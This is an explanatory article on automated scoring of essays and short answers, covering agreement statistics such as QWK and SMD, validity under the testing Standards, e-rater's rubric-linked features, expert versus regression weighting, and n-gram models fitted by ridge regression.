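# Construct-based, n-gram and embedding features in automated scoring: transparency, construct-irrelevant variance and reliance on human ratings

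## What does an automated scoring model do, and what would make its scores valid?

Automated scoring uses computer programs to score constructed responses, such as essays, short written explanations and recorded speech. Test takers compose these answers themselves instead of picking an option from a list. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2022), a teaching unit on the subject, describes the programs as mimicking human scoring and attributes their growing use to faster and cheaper results. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) gives the example of the GRE, a graduate admissions test that more than 655,000 people took in 2012. Each answered two essay questions, which produced over 1.3 million essays to score.

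A test's construct is the skill or knowledge its makers want to measure. The rubric describes what a response must show to earn each score, and a human rating is the score a trained person gives by applying the rubric. A scoring engine is a program that scores responses, usually by predicting the human rating.

### From rated essays to a machine score

*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), published by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, illustrates the whole scoring process with a worked example. The example is a writing test for applicants to a professional school, with two essays, each scored from 1 to 5, and about 10,000 test takers a month. The testing programme is fictitious, but its steps are ordinary. Suppose one applicant has just handed in an essay.

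Most of the work that determines an essay's score is done before the engine scores it. A committee of writing experts approves a rubric, whose top level calls for "a well-articulated response that conveys meaning clearly" and whose bottom level describes fundamental deficiencies in writing. Raters study exemplars (responses whose scores a group of experts has agreed on), pass a qualifying test and then rate essays by earlier applicants. Some of those rated essays form the training sample, which has to resemble the population of future test takers in both background and ability because the engine has no other information about what a 2 or a 4 looks like.

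A first algorithm then turns every essay in the training sample into numbers called features. In the ETS case, the organisation's essay engine, e-rater, produces ten features, which cover matters such as grammar and essay structure. For a spoken response, the program would first have to convert the audio into text. McCaffrey and colleagues use "feature" for anything a program extracts from a response, whether or not it is linked to the rubric, but some writers reserve the word for measures with such a link.

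Next comes a prediction rule, which takes the features as input and returns a score. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

M = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here M is the machine score, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring M as close as possible to the human ratings across the training sample, usually by minimizing the average squared difference. Developers can replace the weighted sum with a much more complex model, such as a neural network, but the target is almost always still the human rating.

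A scoring rule with enough features can match its training essays well by fitting chance patterns in that sample. Developers therefore test it on a held-out sample, a set of responses that also have human ratings but were not used to fit the rule. With RSMTool, an ETS package for building and evaluating scoring models, the researcher supplies rated responses and their features, and the package fits a regression model and reports its performance on held-out data. McCaffrey and colleagues advise developers to compare candidate rules within the training data and to keep the held-out sample for the rule they finally choose. If developers used the held-out sample to choose the rule, its good result there would be partly due to luck.

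The applicant's essay enters the engine only at this point. A filter first checks whether it is blank, too short, off topic or in the wrong language, because the fitted rule cannot sensibly score such texts. If the essay passes, the program computes its ten features, applies the existing weights and returns, say, 3.7. The fictitious programme averages this unrounded score with one human rating, so a rating of 4 would give 3.85, and it brings in more raters when the two scores are too far apart. Real programmes divide scoring between people and machines in various ways. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a guide from the state's education department, describes a mixture of human and automated scoring for English essays, and human scoring alone for answers in science, mathematics and civics.

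The program does not compare the essay with the rubric at any point in this sequence. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* gives this as a main reason to doubt the method, because testing programmes presume that raters match a response to the scoring rules directly, whereas an engine typically uses human scores to determine which features count and how much. The rubric affects the machine score through the raters who applied it and, in some engines, through the people who chose the features.

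### Agreement with human raters

The obvious way to judge an engine on held-out responses is to count how often its score equals the human one. That count treats a miss by one point and a miss by four as equally bad, and it flatters an engine that gives nearly everyone a 3 on a test where most people deserve a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* gives it in this form, where H is the human score, M the machine score and a bar marks a mean:

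QWK = 2 · Cov(M, H) / [Var(H) + Var(M) + (M̄ − H̄)²]

The variances measure how spread out each set of scores is, and the covariance measures how far the two sets rise and fall together. All of them use the number of responses, N, as the divisor. The denominator equals the average squared difference expected if the same human and machine scores were paired at random. QWK is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the observed average squared difference to that chance value. It is 1 when the scores are identical, 0 when they agree only as well as randomly paired scores would, and negative when they agree less well than that.

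Six made-up essays and two made-up engines are enough to show how it behaves.

| Essay | Human | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The human scores have a mean of 3 and a variance of 10/6. Engine A's scores have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 5.5/6, and their covariance with the human scores is 7/6. The squared difference between the means is 0.25, or 1.5/6. So

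QWK = (14/6) / (10/6 + 5.5/6 + 1.5/6) = 14/17 ≈ 0.82

Engine B matches the human score on five of the six essays, compared with three for engine A, but it gives the best essay a 2, three points below the human score. That miss adds 9 to the sum of squared differences, while engine A's three one-point misses add 3 in total. Engine B's scores have a mean of 2.5 and a variance that is again 5.5/6, but their covariance with the human scores is only 4/6, so its QWK is 8/17, or about 0.47.

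QWK can still look healthy when an engine is too generous overall, and for that reason evaluators also report the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (M̄ − H̄) / σ_H

Here σ_H is the standard deviation of the human scores, computed with N − 1. In the example it is about 1.41, so engine A's SMD is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. Its average score is about a third of a standard deviation above the human average.

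*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a brief from the testing company ACT, lists the thresholds that the industry customarily applies. QWK between human and machine should be at least 0.70, and the SMD should lie between −0.15 and 0.15. The human–machine QWK should also be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, so an engine with a QWK of 0.72 fails on a task where two human raters reach 0.90. By these rules engine A passes on QWK and fails on SMD, but six essays are too few to judge a real engine.

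All three thresholds come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. RSMTool changed its definition of the SMD in version 7, so its SMD now differs slightly from theirs, and its values no longer match those from earlier versions. McCaffrey and colleagues hold that no single threshold suits every test, since the right one depends on how people will use the scores. Agreement with a single rating also depends on how much error that rating contains. A newer statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), corrects for this.

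### What would make the scores valid

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), is the usual authority on validity in American testing. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, nobody can validate a scoring engine once and for all, because the same scores might be good enough to guide a pupil's next draft but not to refuse someone a university place.

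The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still current, and in March 2026 the official site had no newer edition in English. A revision is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people responsible for it, and the committee has since presented proposed changes to members of the sponsoring associations.

Two problems can make scores less valid. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct, and construct under-representation is the failure of scores to reflect parts of the construct.

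An applicant who works a polished, memorised passage into a test essay may gain points that have nothing to do with the ability to write on the set question. That gain is construct-irrelevant variance. A score can also under-represent the construct by covering only part of the skill, as when the rubric rewards a sound argument but the score takes no account of argument. Zhang saw under-representation as the main limitation of the scoring engines of 2013, which could check subject–verb agreement and spelling but could not directly assess argument, critical thinking or awareness of an audience.

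A science example comes from the 2026 grade 8 test in Massachusetts. According to the Massachusetts DESE scoring guide, students must use a table of crop data to explain which crop contributes most to rising global temperatures and which allows the greatest number of species, and describe a way to reduce one crop's environmental impact. People score this question, but suppose an engine did. If it took points off for misspelled, halting English in an answer that named the right crops and cited the right figures, the lost points would be construct-irrelevant variance.

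The score would under-represent the construct if the engine gave full credit for naming the crops and ignored the evidence from the table. Riordan, Wiley and colleagues note in *Automated scoring of science explanations for multiple NGSS dimensions and knowledge integration* that the Next Generation Science Standards, an American framework for school science, call for combining core ideas, concepts that cut across disciplines, and the practices of science and engineering. A score based on crop names would leave out one of these practices, reasoning from data.

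Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the score is meant to measure. Massachusetts marks its English essays partly for standard English conventions, so a count of spelling errors belongs in the essay score, but it would add irrelevant variance to the science score.

The 2014 *Standards* sort evidence for validity into five kinds, which form parts of one case rather than five kinds of validity. Evidence based on test content comes from comparing the tasks, their wording and their scoring with the domain the construct covers. Evidence based on response processes concerns whether test takers use the intended skill and whether raters apply the intended criteria. Evidence based on internal structure concerns whether the parts of the test relate to one another as the definition of the construct implies. Evidence based on relations to other variables concerns whether scores correlate more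 strongly with other measures of the same skill than with measures of different skills. Evidence about consequences concerns whether the promised benefits of testing appear and whether any harm results from construct under-representation or construct-irrelevant variance.

Agreement with human ratings is evidence of a relation to another variable. According to McCaffrey and colleagues, it is by far the most important evidence for automated scores, and often the only evidence anyone provides. They also argue that it is not enough on its own to show that the scores are valid. For example, reliable reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly, but no one concludes that the two tests measure the same thing.

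The other reason is that disagreement between a rater and an engine can mean something different from disagreement between two raters. When a programme assigns raters to essays at random, the gap between two raters' scores can be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance. The gap between a rater's score and an engine's may be partly systematic, for instance if the engine gives half a point too much to everyone who writes in a certain style. The same QWK, say 0.75, can therefore reflect quite different errors in the two cases.

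### Four kinds of engine on a scale of transparency

That kind of systematic error is easier to find when people can see what goes into the score, and engines differ greatly in how visible this is. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of scoring a response by transparency, with human rating first. That placement is somewhat debatable, since Zhang observed that little research existed on how raters think while scoring. Still, raters work from a written rubric, and a supervisor can ask them for their reasons.

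Engines with construct-based features come next. Each feature is a measured property that developers chose because it represents something in the rubric. For example, the rate of grammar errors represents command of grammar. Engines that use general linguistic features, typically n-grams, come after those. An n-gram feature records the presence or count of a particular sequence of n words or characters, so "carbon dioxide" is a two-word n-gram. An engine may use thousands of these features, and each is readable, but developers didn't choose them individually for their relevance to the rubric.

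Embeddings are even less transparent. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, so someone who looked at the 200th would learn nothing about the essay.

The fourth kind of engine is a prompted language model. The tester writes instructions, typically with the rubric and perhaps a few scored examples, and the model returns a score. Unlike the other three kinds, it doesn't need the fitting step, in which a sample of human ratings determines how the features combine. Its scores have no explicit link to human ratings unless developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on rated responses. Without that link, testers can still compare its scores with human ratings, but they cannot argue that the model is sound on the grounds that it was built to predict those ratings.

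Human ratings can support the scores from all three kinds of fitted engine, but some engines depend on that support more than others. The developer of a construct-based engine can also defend each feature separately, by showing that it measures what its name implies and that the rubric asks for it. A single word pair among thousands, or a single entry in an embedding, can't be defended in this way, so the case for n-gram and embedding engines depends more on the human ratings.

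## How do models built on rubric-linked features score a response?

Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade of 1966 was the first essay-scoring program. Page used the term trins (short for "intrinsic variables") for the qualities that matter in an essay, such as diction and fluency, and proxes (short for "approximations") for the quantities a computer can measure in their place, such as average sentence length and the number of paragraphs. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) reports that Page's original program used about 30 proxes, mostly surface counts of this kind, and weighted them by regression on human scores.

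All engines that learn from human ratings use measurable proxies ("proxes") for the intrinsic qualities of a response ("trins"), but the developers of a construct-based engine can name the quality each proxy stands for. ETS moved e-rater in this direction between its first and second versions.

### From sixty features to ten

E-rater 1.3 computed about 60 linguistic features for each essay, such as the number of subjunctive auxiliary verbs. Stepwise regression then selected a subset, usually 8 to 12 features, by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the prediction of human ratings until the improvement became negligible. ETS repeated this procedure for every prompt (the set question), so the features and their weights could differ between prompts.

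Many of the 60 features overlapped, and when two features carry nearly the same information, chance differences between training samples can decide which one the procedure keeps. Attali and Burstein (2006) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that the same feature could raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another. A student who wrote the same way on both could get different scores, although the raters had used one rubric throughout. It was also unclear how much the chosen features added. Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that an early e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language, beyond what essay length predicted.

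Version 2 has a small fixed set of features. Attali and Burstein describe ten, and the right-hand column below gives the kind of rubric language each one represents.

| Feature | How e-rater computes it | Rubric language |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Rate of errors such as faulty agreement or verb forms | Control of grammar |
| Usage | Rate of errors such as wrong words | Correct use of words |
| Mechanics | Rate of spelling and punctuation errors | Command of conventions |
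| Style | Rate of overused words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences | Varied, readable sentences |
| Organisation | Parts of a standard essay that are present | Clear structure |
| Development | Average length of those parts | Ideas supported with detail |
| Vocabulary | Index of how common the essay's words are | Word choice |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word | Word choice |
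| Closest score level | Score level whose essays have the most similar words | Relevant content |
| Similarity to top essays | Similarity of the essay's words to those in the best essays | Relevant content |

To find grammatical errors, e-rater uses a large body of edited text. It counts how often pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech occur there, and flags pairs in the student's essay that are much rarer than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. The error features then take this form:

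log[(errors + 1) / words]

The added 1 handles essays with no errors, since zero has no logarithm. It also makes the feature depend partly on length. A 100-word essay with no grammar errors has a rate of 1/100, the same as a 400-word essay with three errors (4/400). This is partly reasonable, because a longer essay gives the writer more chances to make errors, but the feature no longer measures only accuracy.

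To measure organisation, e-rater uses a program, trained on human-annotated essays, to label each stretch of text as introductory material, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion. It then compares the result with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. It gives no credit for a fourth main point. An essay with two supported points and no conclusion lacks three elements: a main point, its support and the conclusion.

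The two content features need essays that raters have already scored. E-rater represents each essay, and each score level's collection of training essays, as a list of word weights. The weight of word i in an essay is

Wᵢ = (Fᵢ / MaxF) × log(N / Nᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, MaxF is the count of the essay's most frequent word, N is the number of training essays and Nᵢ is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 600 training essays on the length of the school year. If "school" appears in all of them, its weight is zero, because log(600/600) = 0. If "curriculum" appears in 60, log(600/60) is 1 in base 10, so the word has a weight of 0.5 in an essay that uses it three times and whose most frequent word occurs six times. E-rater then calculates the cosine between the essay's list of weights and the list for each of the six score levels. The cosine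 is 0 when two lists share no weighted words and 1 when their weights are in the same proportions. One feature is the score level with the highest cosine, and the other is the essay's cosine with the highest score level.

Attali and Burstein's claim that e-rater scores can be computed and interpreted without human scores is not quite right for these two features, because human ratings determine which essays represent each score level. The claim is more accurate for a model that leaves them out. On more than 25,000 essays from 64 prompts, a model with only the other eight features agreed with raters about as well as one with all ten.

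On the same essays, a single model for all the prompts in a testing programme did as well as separate models for each prompt. But in later studies by Ramineni and colleagues, cited by Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, prompt-specific e-rater models outperformed general ones on GRE and TOEFL essays. A general model still has the advantage of giving each feature the same weight on every prompt, as a common rubric would suggest.

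### From features to a score

E-rater V.2 standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation above average. The program takes a weighted average of these values and rescales the result to fit the score scale.

The following invented example uses five features, with signs arranged so that higher is always better.

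| Feature | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | +0.5 | 0.15 | +0.075 |
| Mechanics | −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.050 |
| Organisation | +1.0 | 0.35 | +0.350 |
| Development | +0.5 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| Vocabulary | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to 0.5. Suppose that in the training sample these sums have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the human ratings have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. One unit of the sum is then worth 1.2/0.6 = 2 points, and the score is

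3.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.6

This rounds to 5 on a whole-number scale from 1 to 6. If the essay had no conclusion and only its organisation value changed, from +1.0 to 0, the sum would be 0.15 and the score 3.9, which rounds to 4. Correcting enough spelling to raise mechanics by one standard deviation would add only 0.2. Anyone with the weights can do these calculations for any essay.

The stretching step corrects for the fact that ordinary regression predictions vary less than the ratings they predict. If predictions correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, their standard deviation is only 0.7 times as large, and few essays get a 1 or a 6. Attali and Burstein give machine scores the same mean and spread as a single rater's because they want the engine to use the whole scale when it serves as a second rater. They acknowledge that the narrower scores would generally show higher agreement.

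Developers can estimate the weights by regression, borrow them from a similar test or ask writing experts to choose them. They can also mix these methods, for instance by capping a large regression weight or setting a weight to zero when regression gives it the wrong sign. In the mid-2000s ETS commonly fixed the weight of essay length, then a separate feature, at 30 per cent. Attali and Burstein describe an application in which users choose the weights and set the scoring standard with a few benchmark essays. GRE test developers used five such essays to build a model for one of their essay tasks.

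### Experts against regression

Ben-Simon and Bennett tested the effect of letting experts choose the weights. They used one informative and one persuasive essay from each of 1,255 eighth-grade students, who had taken an online writing test in 2002 for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American government's survey of school attainment. They trained the models on the essays of 250 students and tested them on those of the other 1,005.

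They recruited two committees of five, made up of classroom teachers, state education staff and academics. The members first weighted five broad dimensions of writing, before learning how e-rater measured them. They then saw the features, twelve in the version used here, and revised their weights. One committee (the "informed" committee) also saw the weights that regression had produced, and the other (the "blind" committee) did not. The percentage weights for the informative essay were as follows:

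| Dimension | Informed committee, first and final | Blind committee, first and final | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13, 25 | 16, 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 37, 24 | 36, 29 | 14 |
| Topic-specific vocabulary | 28, 19 | 35, 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11, 13 | 9, 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11, 19 | 4, 2 | 30 (fixed in advance) |

The two committees' initial average weights were similar. Both committees thought that organisation and topical content should make up most of the score, whereas these made up a fifth of it in the regression model. Individual members disagreed considerably, however, with weights for organisation and development ranging from 0 to 50 within the blind committee. Some members also disliked how e-rater measured certain dimensions and moved weight to the features they found least objectionable, so the final weights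 partly reflect their opinion of the program.

Ben-Simon and Bennett then scored the test essays with e-rater 1.3, which used stepwise regression, and with e-rater 2.1 under three sets of weights, one from regression, one from the informed committee and one from the blind committee. The table gives correlations for the informative essay first and the persuasive essay second. The NAEP writing score in the middle row comes from different essays by the same students, marked by different raters.

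| Correlation with | One human rating | Version 1.3 | Regression weights | Informed committee | Blind committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two human ratings | – | .72, .72 | .73, .75 | .74, .75 | .67, .70 |
| NAEP writing score | .52, .56 | .46, .47 | .49, .53 | .49, .53 | .44, .52 |
| Essay length | .57, .66 | .74, .81 | .81, .84 | .87, .87 | .73, .76 |

The informed committee's scores showed no loss in correlation with the raters' scores, but matched them exactly somewhat less often. The blind committee's correlation was lower by about 0.05. That loss would be acceptable if the raters were at fault, and Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that they might be. Raters have to work fast and agree with one another, so they may rely too heavily on errors in grammar and spelling, which are quick to spot and hard to dispute. Regression would reproduce that habit. But the blind committee's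 scores did no better at predicting scores on the students' other NAEP essays, so there is no sign that its weights captured writing skill more accurately. This comparison cannot settle the matter, because raters with similar habits may have marked those essays too.

Weights can be misleading even when everyone can see them. The informed committee cut the weight of essay length from 30 to 19 per cent, but its scores became more strongly related to length. It had moved weight to organisation and development, which version 2.1 measured by the number of discourse units and their average length in words. The product of these two measures is roughly the essay's word count. The same overlap probably explains why regression gave organisation and development little weight in the NAEP study but generally the most in Attali and Burstein's models, which had no separate length feature.

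Ben-Simon and Bennett also sent the committees the essays whose expert-weighted scores were furthest from the human rating. Each committee received 60 essays per prompt, with gaps of two to four points between the scores. The members saw both scores without knowing which was which, and chose one or supplied their own. In three of the four sets, their judgments correlated significantly more strongly with the human rating than with any automated score. The blind committee's judgments correlated at .80 and .86 with the human rating, compared with .28 and .36 with the model that used the committee's own weights. Content and organisation accounted for 69 to 76 per cent of the reasons they gave. Some of the essays that e-rater had scored too high only restated the prompt.

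These results suggest that the features limited the scores more than the weights did. Ben-Simon and Bennett recommend starting from regression weights and letting experts adjust them moderately. This expert review can also count as evidence of validity.

### Equal weights

A simpler alternative is to give every feature the same weight. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, found that an equal-weights score was as reliable as the usual e-rater score and correlated significantly less with essay length. Both scores reproduced the differences between countries and between prompts found in the human scores.

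Attali also ran a factor analysis, which identifies groups of features that rise and fall together, and found three groups: word use, grammar and discourse. The equal-weights score was consistent with this structure. This makes it easier to say what the score measures, since no group dominates merely because it predicted the raters' scores best.

Very different sets of positive weights can rank essays in much the same order, because essays that do well on one feature tend to do well on others. In the NAEP study, one committee gave topic-specific vocabulary 19 per cent of the weight and the other gave it 40 per cent, but their scores for the informative essay still correlated at .86.

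Equal weights also make it possible to put pupils of different ages on one scale. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills*, describe a study in which Attali and Powers weighted eight features equally to score 34,630 essays from grades 4 to 12. Performance on the features rose steadily with grade. From grade 8 upwards, the features again formed three groups, which Attali and Powers interpreted as fluency, sentence conventions and word choice. In grades 4 and 6, fluency and conventions merged into one group, so a profile of separate trait scores would mean something slightly different for younger pupils. For adult test takers, *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks*, an ETS report, supports such profiles. It tested whether a trait score on one task predicted the same trait on another task better than the overall e-rater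 score did.

### The same design for speech

SpeechRater, the ETS engine for scoring spoken English, applies this approach to recordings. A speech recogniser first produces a transcript with the start and end time of each word. The program uses this to compute features such as speaking rate, the frequency and length of pauses, how closely the speaker's sounds match a model of expected pronunciation, and range of vocabulary. A model with weights fitted to human ratings then combines these features into a score.

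Raters using the TOEFL speaking rubrics consider delivery, language use and topic development. Features that measure pauses and pronunciation represent delivery quite directly, but few features come close to representing topic development. Speech recognition also adds a source of error that typed essays don't have. A misrecognised word carries over into the vocabulary and grammar features but affects timing measures less.

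### What the features leave out

In the invented example above, reversing every factual claim in the essay would hardly change the score, because the sentences would still be grammatical and the supporting ideas would still be present and about as long as before. The development feature counts forty words of irrelevant detail the same as forty words of evidence.

The NAEP committees listed what they thought e-rater missed. It had no measure of personal voice, figurative language, purposeful repetition or awareness of an audience, and it appeared to take no explicit account of cohesion, the way sentences connect. The only organisation it recognised was the five-paragraph essay. Members also objected that harder words are not necessarily better. Some of their complaints also applied to the NAEP rubrics, which they thought gave too little attention to the quality of ideas.

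Barkaoui and Woodworth cite work by Shermis and colleagues in which content accounted for only 1 to 6 per cent of the variance in scores from Criterion, an ETS writing service that uses e-rater. They also cite an experiment in which McGee changed the order of sentences and the truth of statements in a set of essays, and the automated scores stayed the same. People trying to fool e-rater itself exploit similar gaps. Attali and Burstein accept that their features "do not obviously cover all the important aspects of writing quality".

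Their main statistical evidence on the other side comes from almost 2,000 students who each wrote two essays. They correlated e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the other and corrected for the unreliability of both. The corrected correlation was .97, which they take as evidence that the two methods measure a very similar construct. But they also cite a 1979 study in which the same kind of estimate gave a correlation of .90 between a multiple-choice test of written English and essay tests. A multiple-choice test requires no writing, so the .97 is open to the same doubt as the high correlations between reading and mathematics scores.

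Deane and Quinlan, who worked on e-rater at ETS, defend its partial coverage by arguing that basic and higher-level writing skills go together. They reason that working memory is limited, so a writer who struggles with spelling and sentence construction has less attention left for generating and organising ideas. Fluent and accurate writing should therefore predict the higher-level skills that depend on it, even though e-rater doesn't measure them. Deane and Quinlan acknowledge that the validity of the scoring model relies on strong correlations between different aspects of writing quality.

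*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, a 2008 ETS report, supports the correlations. Raters scored six separate qualities of each essay. All six ratings correlated with one another and with the overall rating, and several e-rater features were strongly associated with them. However, the report attributes the high correlations largely to the influence of essay length on every rating. If so, part of the apparent general link between good grammar and good argument may only be the tendency of raters to give longer essays higher marks for everything.

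The links also vary between groups and tasks. Deane and Quinlan themselves review research on the length of t-units (main clauses with whatever depends on them), a common measure of sentence complexity. In one study it predicted essay quality in grade 5 but not in grades 8 or 11, and in another it predicted quality in grade 10 but not in grades 6 or 12. Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater scores with human ratings of particular writing qualities in 192 essays by 48 learners of English. Some associations differed significantly between two TOEFL tasks, and they tended to be stronger after a period of English study than before it. The sample is small, but a defence based on correlations has to hold for each population and task where the engine is used.

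Even where the correlations are strong, they hold only on average. They are little help to a student who argues well in faulty English, or to a university that admits someone who writes smoothly but argues badly, because e-rater does not measure the quality of the argument.

A broader objection is that the large-scale tests associated with automated scoring under-represent writing as the writing community understands it. Condon (2013) makes this argument in *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays* and recommends assessments developed within institutions instead. On this view, better features would not solve the problem, because the essays give too little evidence of writing skill.

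Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, defend a more limited use, in which e-rater supplies one of two ratings and a person supplies the other. The person can judge the content and argument that the features miss. But if the programme averages the two ratings, the person's judgment counts for only half, so a rater who takes two points off for a baseless argument lowers the final score by one.

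## How do n-gram and embedding models score the same response?

Reversing the facts in an essay hardly affects its e-rater score, but science questions should mostly measure whether students know the facts. An engine that scores them needs features that depend on what the student claimed. N-gram models use the words and phrases of the answer as features, while embedding models use numbers that a language model computes from the whole text.

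### Three answers in a table

Suppose a test asks why burning coal makes the planet warmer, and the rubric gives 2 points for explaining that carbon dioxide traps heat. Three invented students, A, B and C, answer as follows. A rater gives 2 points to A and 0 to B and C.

- A: carbon dioxide traps heat
- B: carbon dioxide never traps heat
- C: heat traps carbon dioxide

An n-gram program lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in these answers, and records a 1 if an answer contains the sequence and a 0 if it does not. A real data set has a row for each answer and a column for each sequence, but the table here swaps them to make it easier to read.

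| Sequence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| traps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| never | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dioxide traps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| traps heat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dioxide never | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| never traps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| heat traps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| traps carbon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Answer B contains the word "never" and the two word pairs that include it, which A lacks. But B also contains "traps heat", so a model that gives this pair a large positive weight will give B some credit. Answer C has the same single words as A, so a model with only one-word features would give them the same score, whatever its weights. Two-word features distinguish them, because only C contains "heat traps" and "traps carbon".

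Counting pairs of neighbouring words does not detect every reversal. "The heat increases because the gas increases" and "the gas increases because the heat increases" make opposite claims about cause, but they contain the same five words and the same six pairs. Their rows in the table are identical, so no model fitted to that table can score them differently. Including three-word sequences such as "because the gas" would distinguish them.

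Negation causes a similar problem when it is far from the claim. "It is not true that carbon dioxide traps heat" contains all seven of A's sequences. Only additional sequences like "not" and "not true" mark it as wrong. But "not" also occurs in good answers, such as "carbon dioxide traps heat but oxygen does not". A weighted sum has only one weight for "not", which has to be a compromise between these uses.

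With real samples, the number of columns grows quickly. In *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and Cahill (2017) extracted features from more than 230,000 rated responses to 130 school questions. They recorded whether each response contained each word, word pair and sequence of two to five characters. Character sequences help with misspellings and word endings. For example, "trapps" and "trapped" both contain "trap", so they share several features with "traps".

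They also used a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence, to extract triples of two words and the relation between them. Answer A gives "traps, object, heat", while C gives "traps, subject, heat". Triples can connect words that are not adjacent. In "carbon dioxide in the air traps heat", the pair "dioxide traps" does not appear, but "dioxide" is still the subject of "traps". Triples do not help with the two "because" sentences, since both clauses have the same verb and a triple does not record which "increases" it came from.

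The last group of features represents length. If an answer has c characters, its length bin is log₂(1 + c), rounded down. A has 25 characters and falls in bin 4, and B has 31 and falls in bin 5. Each bin covers about twice as many lengths as the one before it.

This method produced an average of about 46,000 features per question, most of them character sequences. Questions had about 1,800 responses on average, so there were roughly 26 times as many features as responses. The number of features increased more with the length of answers than with the number of answers.

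### Fitting more weights than there are answers

E-rater V.2 has ten features and is trained on large samples of essays, so least squares can normally find a single best set of weights. The coal example has twelve features but only three answers, so many sets of weights reproduce the ratings perfectly. The table shows three of these sets and the scores each would give two new answers.

| Weights other than zero | A, B, C | "carbon dioxide in the air traps heat" | "no idea" |
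|---|---|---|---|
| "dioxide traps" +2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "traps heat" +2, "never" −2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant +2, "never" −2, "heat traps" −2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

These models do equally well on the training answers, but one marks a correct new answer wrong and another gives full marks to "no idea".

Ordinary least squares has infinitely many equally good solutions when there are more features than responses. Let X be the table with one row per response and one column per feature, y the list of human ratings and b the list of weights. Least squares looks for the b that minimises the sum of squared differences between y and Xb. If X has more columns than rows, there is a list v, not all zeros, for which Xv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to b changes the weights but leaves every training score, and therefore the sum of squared differences, unchanged.

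Ridge regression resolves this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − Mᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

where Mᵢ is the machine score for response i and λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When features outnumber responses, XᵀX has no inverse. Adding λ to its diagonal makes it invertible, so there is exactly one solution.

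With λ = 1 and no constant, the coal example gives these weights:

| Sequences | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| "dioxide traps" | 0.54 |
| "traps heat" | 0.32 |
| The five sequences that all three answers contain | 0.12 |
| The three sequences with "never" | −0.23 |
| "heat traps", "traps carbon" | −0.20 |

The scores are now 1.46 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.20 for C. They no longer match the ratings exactly because the penalty discourages the larger weights that a perfect match would need. The model gives 0.91 to "carbon dioxide in the air traps heat", since it ignores words that were not in the training answers, and 0 to "no idea". A larger λ would pull all the weights closer to zero. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the training sample and testing it on the rest.

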